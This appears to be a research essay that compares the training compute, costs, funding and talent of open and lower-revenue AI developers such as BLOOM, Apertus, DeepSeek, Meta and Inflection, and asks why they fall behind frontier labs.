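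BLOOM was about the same size as OpenAI's GPT-3 and took slightly more computation to train, but GPT-3 was two years older. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 a month after BLOOM's training ended, using about 50 times as many operations. Compute therefore explains most of the gap between BLOOM and GPT-4, and BLOOM's developers had less compute because they had less money.

BLOOM was also trained on little text for its size, about 366 billion tokens, or two per parameter. Less than three weeks after the run began, researchers at DeepMind published evidence that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, D = 20N, so C ≈ 120N², and BLOOM's 3.9 × 10²³ operations would have been better used to train a model of about 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. A company could have stopped and started again, but BigScience had a fixed allocation on a shared machine.

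BigScience built BLOOM mainly to work in 46 human languages, many of which commercial developers had neglected. Only about 30% of its training text was in English, which also lowered its scores on English benchmarks.

The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 40B in May 2023 and Falcon 180B that September. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens using about 7 million A100-hours on Amazon's cloud. That was several times the compute used for the largest Llama 2 model, but Falcon 180B scored only about a point higher on Hugging Face's leaderboard. Its training data was mostly web pages and only about 3% code, which probably limited its programming ability.

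Ai2 was not short of money or compute, at least by the standards of open models in 2023, but it had used its chips less well than Meta had, and far less well than Mistral did three months later with Mixtral. Its later models were efficient and much smaller, with up to 11 billion parameters in 2024 and up to 34 billion in 2025. When Ai2 compared Olmicro with other small models whose training compute was known, only Falcon-H1 scored higher for a similar amount of compute.

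Abu Dhabi stayed interested in frontier AI. MGX, a state-backed investment company there, bought shares in both OpenAI and xAI in 2024. The government could have put money into its own laboratory's next large training run, but it invested in companies with customers instead.

### Apertus and K2

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It is fully open and has versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Public institutions paid for it, partly through a grant of 20 million Swiss francs to the wider research programme. Training the larger model on 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages took about 6 million chip-hours on the public supercomputer Alps, using up to 4,096 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would have cost $12 million, more than four times Ai2's figure for Olmo 3.

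Apertus's results were weak for the amount of compute used to train it. In the comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus scored below OLMo 2 32B on all 16 tests, although OLMo 2 was six months older and was trained with about a fifth of the operations. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Apertus scored 36% and OLMo 2 scored 49%. Ai2 ran these tests and included a model of its own, but Apertus trailed too consistently for test settings to explain the gap.

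Language and post-training are better explanations for Apertus's results than restrictions on its data. About 40% of its training text was not in English, while the 16 tests are all in English, and Ai2 had worked on post-training for years. The Apertus team did leave out text from websites that tell AI crawlers to keep away, even if the text had been copied before the site objected, and trained the model in a way that discourages it from memorising passages. But researchers on the project had tested the effect of respecting such objections by training models with and without the excluded sites. They found almost no loss of general knowledge, though some loss in specialised fields such as biomedicine. Apertus was built for a country with four national languages and for users who must be able to show where their training data came from, and English competition mathematics was a minor concern.

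K2 comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, and is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The first K2, from 2024, had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better than Llama 2 70B with less compute, but Meta had released the far stronger Llama 3 by then. K2-V2, from December 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens.

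K2-V2 is the strongest of the four public models. Olmo 3.1, with half the parameters, scored higher on 11 of the 15 tests run on both, and K2-V2 did better mainly on tests of knowledge, where size helps. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, released the previous April, scored slightly higher than K2-V2 on 13 of the 15. If K2-V2 was no better than the larger Qwen3 235B, as assumed earlier for Olmo 3, it trailed the frontier by at least a year.

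The table sets these models beside DeepSeek-V3. The operations come from the formula above and are approximate.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens read | Operations | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 0.4 × 10²⁴ | French state |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Abu Dhabi government |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion in use at a time | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Liang Wenfeng |
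| OLMo 2 32B | March 2025 | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Mainly Allen's estate |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Swiss public institutions |
| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | 32 billion | 5.7 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Mainly Allen's foundation |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | Abu Dhabi university |

Falcon 180B, Apertus and K2-V2 each used more computation in training than DeepSeek-V3, which came within six months of the frontier. A shortage of chips for the final run can explain why BLOOM and Olmo were further behind, but not why these three were. DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek's engineers had spent more than a year refining that design on earlier models. Public projects tend to get one large allocation of computing time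 for a single run, and much less for the failed attempts that teach a team how to train a model.

### Whether rank was the aim

Most of these developers would object to being ranked by distance from the frontier. Ai2 says its purpose is to let researchers understand how AI systems are made as well as use them, not to make a profit. It also argues that openness makes each chip-hour more useful, because publishing its data, code and intermediate models saves others from repeating the work, while companies keep their failed experiments private.

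Other researchers have used Olmo's training data to trace a model's reasoning abilities back to the text that produced them, which would be impossible without that data, and to measure how much human writing Olmo reuses. Ai2 also coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in 2024 for training that rewards checkable answers, a few months before DeepSeek's R1 made the method widely known. Nathan Lambert, who led Olmo's post-training until June 2026, describes Ai2's best work as research infrastructure in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* and concedes that the models were far from the frontier even for their size.

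But a model's research value depends partly on how well it performs compared with other models. Before Olmicro, scientists studied how abilities develop using Pythia, a family of models from 2023. Pythia models do no better than guessing on a standard test of general knowledge, so nobody can learn from them how a model acquires that knowledge. When Olmo 3 came out, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that fully open models have to compete on performance and cannot just replicate models from six to twelve months before. By June 2026 he thought open recipes for post-training were as far behind as they had ever been and were falling further behind.

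The reply about purpose is therefore fair to BLOOM and Apertus, whose builders put languages and lawful data ahead of benchmark scores. It fits Ai2 less well, because Ai2 did want to be close to the frontier. In 2025 it took what Lambert calls a slim chance to train a bigger Olmo 3 than it had planned. Full openness may have hurt its models, since a developer that publishes all its training data cannot use text it has licensed privately. That effect was probably small compared with the effect of a final training run that used a third as many operations as DeepSeek-V3's.

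## What it costs to reach the frontier and to stay there

The best-known cost figure for a near-frontier model is the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for V3. That figure is believable for the final training run, but DeepSeek had to spend several times as much before it could start that run. A developer that wants to stay near the frontier has to pay again for each new generation, usually more than for the last.

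### The arithmetic of V3

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates the cost of training by multiplying 2,788,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which comes to about $5.6 million. Pretraining took 2,664,000 of those hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The cluster had 2,048 chips and processed a trillion tokens every 3.7 days, so pretraining on all 14.8 trillion tokens took about 55 days.

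Two checks support these numbers, which some observers doubted. The first uses the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3.4 × 10¹⁴ a second for each chip over the reported pretraining chip-hours. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and an H800 can reach about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at that precision. The chips therefore ran at 23% of their peak speed, within the 15–35% that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. For the second check, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a general formula to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model of V3's size, a tenth below DeepSeek's figure.

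V3 was cheap for its quality. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better and took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, or about $62 million at the same rental price. Llama used all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 used, and took 11 times as many chip-hours to train.

### What the $5.576 million leaves out

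DeepSeek states in the same report that the figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which change or remove one part of a design to see whether it matters. V3 reused V2's mixture-of-experts design and memory-saving form of attention, which DeepSeek had already paid to develop. In post-training, DeepSeek also trained V3 on the outputs of an early model in the R1 series, and the figure excludes that model's cost.

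The $2 rent covers the use of the chips for two months, but DeepSeek builds its own clusters. If an H800 cost about $30,000, the 2,048 chips cost $61 million. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that networking adds 23%, which brings the cluster to about $75 million. DeepSeek could use the cluster again for later models, so only part of that cost belongs to V3. But a developer that cannot rent needs the full $75 million before it can start training.

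SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek spent about $1.6 billion on servers, plus $944 million to operate them. That is probably too high for DeepSeek alone, because the estimate covers chips it shared with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. In the leaked talk of May 2026, as 虎嗅网 summarises it, Liang Wenfeng put DeepSeek's chip stock, most of which had only just arrived, at the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. At $30,000 each, that many chips would cost around $600 million.

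Scaling up from the final run gives a better estimate of what V3 cost to develop. If final runs took the same share of research and development compute at DeepSeek as at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, roughly a tenth to a quarter, V3's $5.6 million final run implies $25 million to $58 million of compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* finds that research staff, including their equity, account for 29–49% of the full cost of developing a model. Adding staff at those rates brings V3's full cost to between $35 million and $115 million, or six to twenty times the published figure.

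The lower half of that range is more likely. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). DeepSeek also completed V3's final training run without having to return to an earlier saved version. But the shares come from companies that released several models a year, and a lab that focuses on one model may divide its compute differently.

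Even $115 million is a small sum by the standards of American developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released two months after V3, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Assuming 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour, that run alone cost about $350 million.

### R1 and V4

DeepSeek reported in the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that training R1 took 147,000 chip-hours and cost $294,000. The total includes R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning without imitating written examples. R1-Zero trained for 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, or 101,000 chip-hours. Creating training examples took another 5,000, and R1 itself took 41,000. The total excludes earlier tests of the method on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on its older A100 chips.

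CTV News compared the $294,000 with Sam Altman's remark that training OpenAI's foundation models had cost much more than $100 million. The figures are not comparable, because the $294,000 paid only for the reasoning stage. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that this was in addition to the cost of V3. The two stages together cost $5.9 million, still a small fraction of Altman's figure.

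DeepSeek has not published V4's chip-hours or training cost, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate them. V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3. At V3's speed per chip, that is 7.9 million chip-hours, or $16 million. The true figure could easily differ by half, because V4 handles attention differently and DeepSeek trained it on much longer texts. Training was also less stable, and DeepSeek had to go back to earlier saved versions when the loss suddenly jumped. Its remedy slowed training by about 20% while in use.

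The table gives the cost of the final run only, at $2 per chip-hour.

| Model | Released | Chip-hours | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 30.8 million | $62 million | Published hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2.8 million | $5.6 million | Published |
| DeepSeek-R1, on top of V3 | January 2025 | 0.15 million | $0.3 million | Published |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 170 million | About $350 million | Middle of Epoch AI's ranges |
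| DeepSeek V4-Flash | April 2026 | About 2 million | About $4 million | Calculated at V3's speed |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 7.9 million | About $16 million | Calculated at V3's speed |

### The argument that revenue becomes necessary

A rich founder could pay for any of the DeepSeek models in the table. Someone who thinks that developers need revenue can accept this and still argue that it will not last:

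1. The cost of building a frontier model grows several-fold every few years.
2. Few owners, foundations or states will pay such sums without a return.
3. A developer that spends far less than the leaders falls behind them.

If all three are true, only developers with sales, or with investors who expect sales, can stay at the frontier.

### How fast the leaders' costs are growing

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. It spent $16 billion in 2025 and plans to spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its computing capacity grew even faster than its spending, because newer chips do more work per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

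These totals overstate the growth in the cost of building a model because they include the cost of serving customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute for serving in 2025 and a smaller share in 2024. Its spending on research and development compute therefore rose about 60%, from about $5 billion to about $8 billion, while the total more than doubled.

The compute used for final training runs does not grow every year either. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI expects growth to resume.

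The leading developers can keep increasing their computing power faster than the world's supply grows for the next few years, but probably not after about 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI together used roughly a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share keeps growing by a third each year, it will reach about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world builds chips and data centres, on which companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year.

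### Who pays without a return

Some owners have paid for compute on the scale of the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI laboratory was using the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2025, not far behind Anthropic's 1.19 million. Meta paid for this compute mostly with advertising revenue, which is an owner's capital just as High-Flyer's profits are. xAI, now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, had the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s.

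Both owners expect a return eventually, and neither case is encouraging for a developer without customers. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek but did not build a leading model with them. xAI has agreed to rent one of its two main data centres, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic's whole compute bill for 2025. xAI evidently expects to gain more by renting out those chips than by training its own models on them.

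Customers now pay for far more of the leaders' compute than they did in 2025, when Anthropic's sales were well below its compute spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May, or about $11 billion a quarter. Its compute spending was due to reach $6 billion in the second quarter. If those reports are right, Anthropic could pay for all its compute from sales, including the compute it uses for research.

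Sales also attract capital. Semafor compared DeepSeek's first funding round of $7.4 billion with recent rounds of $65 billion at Anthropic and $122 billion at OpenAI. No foundation or public laboratory has come close to any of these sums. The second premise is too strong for owners, a few of whom will pay billions for years, but it has held so far for charities and governments.

### What followers save

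The third premise is the weakest, because a developer that accepts being some months behind does not have to match the leaders' spending. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. For example, V4-Flash, described in *DeepSeek-V4*, uses 13 billion parameters per token, about a third as many as V3.2, and its pretraining took roughly a quarter fewer operations than V3's. Before post-training, it beat V3.2 on 17 of the 24 benchmarks that DeepSeek ran, though it was worse on MATH and on one of the two programming tests. Epoch AI finds a similar trend across the industry, with open models that run on a personal computer matching what frontier models could do less than a year earlier.

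Suppose that the leaders' compute grows by a factor g each year, and that better methods divide the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor a each year. A follower that knows the same methods and accepts a lag of L years then needs

r = (g × a)^(−L)

of the leaders' compute. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year, so g is 4. If a is 3, which is only a plausible guess, a follower one year behind needs a twelfth of the leaders' compute, and a follower eight months behind needs about a fifth. A follower with a twentieth would be about 14 months behind, in line with Liang's summary that DeepSeek was one to two years behind on a twentieth of the compute.

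The savings are large, but they do not slow the growth in the follower's costs. For a fixed lag, r is constant, so the follower's compute must also quadruple every year. The compute for DeepSeek's final training runs only tripled between V3 and V4 Pro, or grew about 2.25 times a year. Over those 16 months, its lag grew from 3.5–6 months to about eight months. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a lag of three to six months on reasoning.

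Other costs affect leaders and followers alike. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. Demand from their customers helped push up prices that developers without sales also have to pay.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that followers probably cannot close a tenfold gap in compute by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or learning from the leaders' outputs, although the last of these helps the most. Followers can invent better methods, but the leaders also have excellent researchers, and more chips on which to test ideas. Copying can be fast. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several companies followed OpenAI's o1 with reasoning models of their own within months.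 Epoch AI estimates that R1 took a tenth of o1's training compute, though the o1 figure is speculative. But even when a follower knows exactly what to do, a new training run may take three months, during which the leaders move on.

Liang thinks that the lack of a commercial motive helps DeepSeek. He told investors that companies that depend on sales have little reason to make their models cheap to run, because cheap models bring in less money, whereas DeepSeek can use any savings to train a larger model on the same chips. His point about DeepSeek is more convincing than his point about commercial companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have been short of chips in 2026, and a seller in that position can serve more customers by making its models more efficient.

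A weaker form of the revenue argument still holds. Staying eight months behind the leaders costs a fraction of what they spend, but that cost grows as fast as their spending. An owner can cover it for a few generations of models, but after that the developer needs sales or investors who expect them.

### Chips that money could not buy

DeepSeek's lag might also have little to do with revenue. American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, so DeepSeek could have fallen behind however much money it had. In 2024 Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but that bans on shipments of advanced chips were a problem. He repeated the point to investors in May 2026.

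But in the same talk he said that DeepSeek could not train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all 50 billion yuan of its new funding. He estimated that those models have 800 billion parameters in use. To train one that size, DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting any for research, 李 and 温 report.

Both statements can be true, because the number of chips a developer can get is

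the smaller of M / p and S

where M is its money, p the price of a chip and S the number of chips that sellers will supply. In 2026 supply was the smaller, and DeepSeek had money that it could not spend. If the United States had lifted its controls, DeepSeek would have bought chips until the money ran out, and by Liang's account it would have run out well short of American scale. He named both limits himself. According to 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, he told investors that China could not buy the chips and also invested much less capital than the United States.

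Liang's remark about 50 billion yuan, or more than $7 billion, is still an exaggeration if he meant the training run alone. Training a model with 800 billion active parameters on V4's 33 trillion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. At V3's training speed, that is 130 million H800 chip-hours, or about $260 million. Buying 50,000 GB300 chips would cost $3 billion at $60,000 each. He was probably including research, which takes most of a laboratory's compute, and the chips to run the finished model. He did say that DeepSeek could not afford to use such a model even if it built one.

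His figure of a twentieth may also understate the gap in compute. If Liang was counting in H100s, DeepSeek's 20,000 chips in May 2026 were about one-fortieth of what OpenAI was using for research and training alone at the end of 2025. Liang said that DeepSeek had made its models as large as its chips could train.

Chinese chips have not yet fully replaced Nvidia's. Huawei's chips can run V4 for users, but DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia's, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*. Liang expected the software for Chinese chips to improve greatly within a year, but saw production capacity as the main obstacle.

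Export controls make DeepSeek a poor test of the claim that developers need revenue to stay near the frontier. Its lag grew while it had little revenue and too few chips, and nobody knows how it would have done with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. Mistral is a better test because it could buy any chip it could afford. It had several times DeepSeek's revenue in 2025 but fell further behind the frontier than DeepSeek did. A lack of money is enough to explain Mistral's lag, so a developer can fall behind without export controls.

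### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally get around the US chip controls. They could rent time on advanced Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Data centres in Malaysia became a key source of compute for China's leading laboratories, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. The practice came to Washington's attention after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by August an American agency was mapping which Chinese companies rented chips abroad.

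The US Commerce Department announced a rule on 16 November, effective three days later, that treats remote access to powerful chips as an export. Chinese companies now need a licence to rent these chips in large numbers, and data centres in Malaysia and four other countries need licences too. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China itself despite earlier controls. By comparison, OpenAI's data centres had a total capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, though many Chinese companies share the chips in China.

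A laboratory that loses access to rented chips will probably need longer to train each new model. DeepSeek may be less exposed to this risk than its rivals. Liang said in May that it had built all its own clusters, though it spent some money on rented servers in the following months. Moonshot may have more to lose, since Kimi K3 was the model that drew attention to rented chips.

A longer gap between releases increases a developer's lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose a developer is three months behind when it releases a model, and the frontier keeps moving at a steady pace. Just before its next release, it will be nine months behind if it releases a model every six months, and fifteen months behind if it releases one every year. On the yearly schedule, it spends the last three months of each cycle outside the near-frontier range. Moonshot has paying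 customers and the best open-weight models, but neither would get it the chips it needs.

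## Whether compute and talent are enough

Liang Wenfeng blamed DeepSeek's lag on a shortage of chips, but Meta fell behind DeepSeek in 2025 despite having far more chips. The better Meta's researchers were, the more this counts against the claim that compute and talent are enough.

Some signs of talent are visible before a team releases its model. They include whether the team has people who have trained large models before, whether its engineers can keep thousands of chips busy, and whether the same people stay from one model to the next.

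### Who built the models

Mistral's founders had the most relevant experience. Mensch co-wrote the DeepMind study behind the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. Lample and Lacroix helped build Meta's first Llama model, released about two months before they founded Mistral. That experience explains much of how a start-up with 12 employees in June 2023 could release a model that beat Llama 2 13B by September.

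DeepSeek hired mostly beginners. In July 2024 Liang told Yu, a reporter for the Chinese news site 36Kr, that the people behind V2 were mainly new graduates, doctoral students near the end of their studies and others a few years out of university, and that none had returned from abroad. He said he chose people for their passion and curiosity, but DeepSeek also paid salaries comparable to ByteDance's, according to *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025). The beginners could also learn from High-Flyer's engineers, who had been running a large cluster for about two years before DeepSeek existed.

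The careers of DeepSeek's researchers partly support Liang's description. A June 2026 Hoover Institution study examined 356 people who had signed DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers it could trace, 145 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. But only 10 of the 31 people who signed all seven papers were in that group, so the core of the team had more foreign experience than Liang implied. Johnston and Zegart found in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025) that 63% of the researchers with American ties had spent only one year in the United States.

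Johnston and Zegart also reject the idea that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced people, because its core team members averaged more than 1,500 citations each. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since they counted the citations after V3 and R1 had made the team famous.

Ai2's staff of about 200 came largely from universities, and several of its leaders were professors at the University of Washington. They were strong researchers who learned to train large models on the job. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that he learned about language models in 2023 and joined Ai2 that October, four months before the first OLMo came out. He says Ai2 reacted too slowly when reasoning models arrived, even though it had been doing similar work.

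### What skill saved DeepSeek

DeepSeek's best-known invention, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text. A model looks back at every earlier token as it chooses the next one. To avoid repeating work, it stores a set of numbers for each earlier token at every layer. In the standard design, that set has twice as many numbers as the model's width, so DeepSeek-V2, with a width of 5,120, would store 10,240 per token at each layer. Multi-head latent attention stores 576, or 5.6% as many. Of these, 512 are a compressed list from which the model rebuilds what it needs, and 64 record the token's position.

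V2 has 60 layers, and each number takes two bytes, so a conversation of 32,000 tokens occupies about 2.2 gigabytes instead of 39. An H800 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the saving lets each chip serve many more users at once. This helps explain how DeepSeek could make a profit while charging 1 yuan per million tokens.

The idea for an alternative attention design came from one young researcher, who had been summarising how such designs had changed over the years. DeepSeek formed a team that took months to make it work. Liang told Yu that anyone at the company could use the training cluster without asking permission, and that managers assigned more people and chips once an idea showed promise.

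The saving in training compute came mainly from the mixture-of-experts design, whose sparse layers send each token to only a few groups of parameters (experts). DeepSeek's report on V2 compares V2 with DeepSeek 67B, an earlier model that used all its parameters for every token. The table adds V3 and lists operations calculated as C ≈ 6 × N × D.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Operations per trillion tokens | H800 chip-hours per trillion tokens | Operations per second per chip |
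|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B | 67 billion | 4.0 × 10²³ | 300,600 | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 172,800 | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 2.2 × 10²³ | 180,000 | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ |

V2 needed 69% fewer operations than DeepSeek 67B but only 43% fewer chip-hours, because chips in a sparse model spend more time sending tokens to whichever chip holds the right expert and less time calculating. By V3, DeepSeek's engineers had recovered most of the lost speed, partly by using 8-bit arithmetic. At V2's speed per chip, V3's pretraining would have taken about 4.5 million chip-hours instead of 2.7 million. A developer with only the researchers' design or only the engineers' work on the hardware would have needed considerably more compute.

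In 2024, Liang estimated that the best Chinese teams needed twice the compute of the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and that their less efficient use of data doubled that requirement again. Closing both gaps would have had the same effect as quadrupling their chips. A very skilled team can therefore get by with fewer chips, and one that wastes compute may need more than suppliers will sell it.

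### Llama 4

Meta planned to spend about $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, most of it on AI. It also had advertising revenue, billions of users, and staff who had trained Llama 3.1 405B, among the best open-weight models of 2024. It still did not stay near the frontier, which suggests that compute and experience are not enough.

In April 2025 Meta released two smaller Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, but held back the largest, Behemoth. Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that Meta postponed Behemoth to June and then to the autumn or later. Senior executives blamed the team that built Llama 4.

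The published scores of the smaller models were also misleading. Meta took second place on LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, with a special chat version of Maverick. The downloadable version later came 32nd. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said that Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and had reason to be harsh, but the LMArena results support his claim about the benchmarks.

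Nobody at Meta has publicly explained why Behemoth failed. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), written for SemiAnalysis, gives the most detailed account and presents the technical causes as its authors' belief.

Patel and colleagues think Meta chose a poor way for Behemoth to handle long texts. If a model compares every token with all the earlier ones, the work grows with n², where n is the number of tokens. Cutting the text into chunks of c tokens and comparing each token only with earlier ones in its chunk reduces the work to about n × c. With 100,000 tokens in chunks of 10,000, that is a tenth of the work. But the first token in each chunk isn't compared with anything before it, so the model can lose track of a chain of reasoning that runs past the end of a chunk. Some of Behemoth's layers still covered the whole text, but Patel and colleagues doubt that this was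 enough. They believe Meta lacked the tests that would have exposed the problem early.

Patel and colleagues also think Meta mishandled the expert layers. Usually each token goes to the experts that suit it best, which leaves some experts with too many tokens and others with too few. They say Meta let the experts choose the tokens instead. If 1,000 tokens should each visit two of ten experts on average, each expert takes exactly 200 tokens, and all the chips finish together. But several experts may pick the same token while none picks another. The method also works badly when the finished model writes an answer, because it produces one token at a time and the experts have almost nothing to choose from. Patel and colleagues say Meta returned to the usual method partway through the run, and that the result was meaningfully worse than if it had used that method from the start.

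Meta also replaced its training data during the run, switching from public collections of web pages to pages gathered by its own software. The new data should have been better, but the team struggled to clean it and remove duplicates because it had never done either at such a scale.

Patel and colleagues see a lack of direction behind all of this. Groups within Meta wanted different designs, nobody with authority chose between them, and some changes went into the final model without proper testing. This explanation fits what is on the record better than the complaint of the executives, who were themselves responsible for how the company organised the team.

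OpenAI has also made mistakes in large runs. It tests its models on its own private code, which they should never have seen, but during work on GPT-4.5 its staff found that parts of that code were copies of public code, so the promising scores had come from memorization. OpenAI noticed the problem in time to understand what its results meant, whereas Meta seems to have learned that its methods did not work only after committing most of the run to them.

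Defenders of the claim that compute and talent are enough can reply that Meta had lost its talent by then. Business Insider reported in May 2025 that only three of the 14 authors of the first Llama paper still worked at Meta and that several had joined Mistral. The reply is fair if talent includes having a stable team, but that definition makes the claim much less useful to anyone planning a new laboratory, who can hire experienced people but cannot buy a group that has already worked together for years.

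Meta spent heavily on talent for a new Superintelligence team. It paid more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and brought in Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to help lead the team. Patel and colleagues put the typical offer to a researcher for the team at $200 million over four years, about a hundred times what the researcher's peers earned. Some leading people at OpenAI turned down offers of more than $1 billion.

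By September 2026 Meta had launched a new family of models and an assistant called Muse. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch, a prominent researcher who had joined from the start-up Thinking Machines less than a year earlier, delayed leaving until the launch. It describes the Muse models as open source. In Raschka's comparison that December, the best American open-weight model came from Amazon. If Raschka included Muse, Meta's open models were no closer to the frontier than Amazon's after more than a year of record spending.

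### A start-up with chips and famous founders

Inflection AI is a better match for the developers with little revenue. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with Karén Simonyan, a leading DeepMind researcher, and the investor Reid Hoffman. It raised about $1.5 billion and in 2023 announced plans for a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips, about ten times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3.

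Inflection released its third main model, Inflection-2.5, in March 2024. Inflection reported that the model reached 94% of GPT-4's average score on a set of benchmarks with 40% as much training compute. GPT-4 was then a year old, so Inflection was only just near the frontier. Less than two weeks later, Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the company's 70 or so staff left for Microsoft, which paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models.

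Compute and talent got Inflection within about a year of the frontier but were not enough to keep it there. The founders did not say that they left for lack of revenue, but the likeliest explanation is that the next generation of models would have cost far more, and investors had little evidence that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, would ever earn enough to cover the expense. Pi was free and had about six million monthly users, and the company that remained turned to selling models to businesses.

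Some other companies with money and able staff have also stopped building their own models, though they may have judged that copying or buying one was cheaper. In 2024 Liang expected only two or three of China's six other leading model start-ups to survive. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) cites a recruiter who told the Chinese outlet Tech Planet that, by late 2026, only about a dozen Chinese companies could still afford heavy spending on pretraining.

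### Keeping staff without revenue

Meta's typical offer to a single researcher is $200 million, more than the $152 million that the National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded to Ai2. In China, the highest pay packages reach about 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year, one-eighteenth of the yearly value of Meta's offer.

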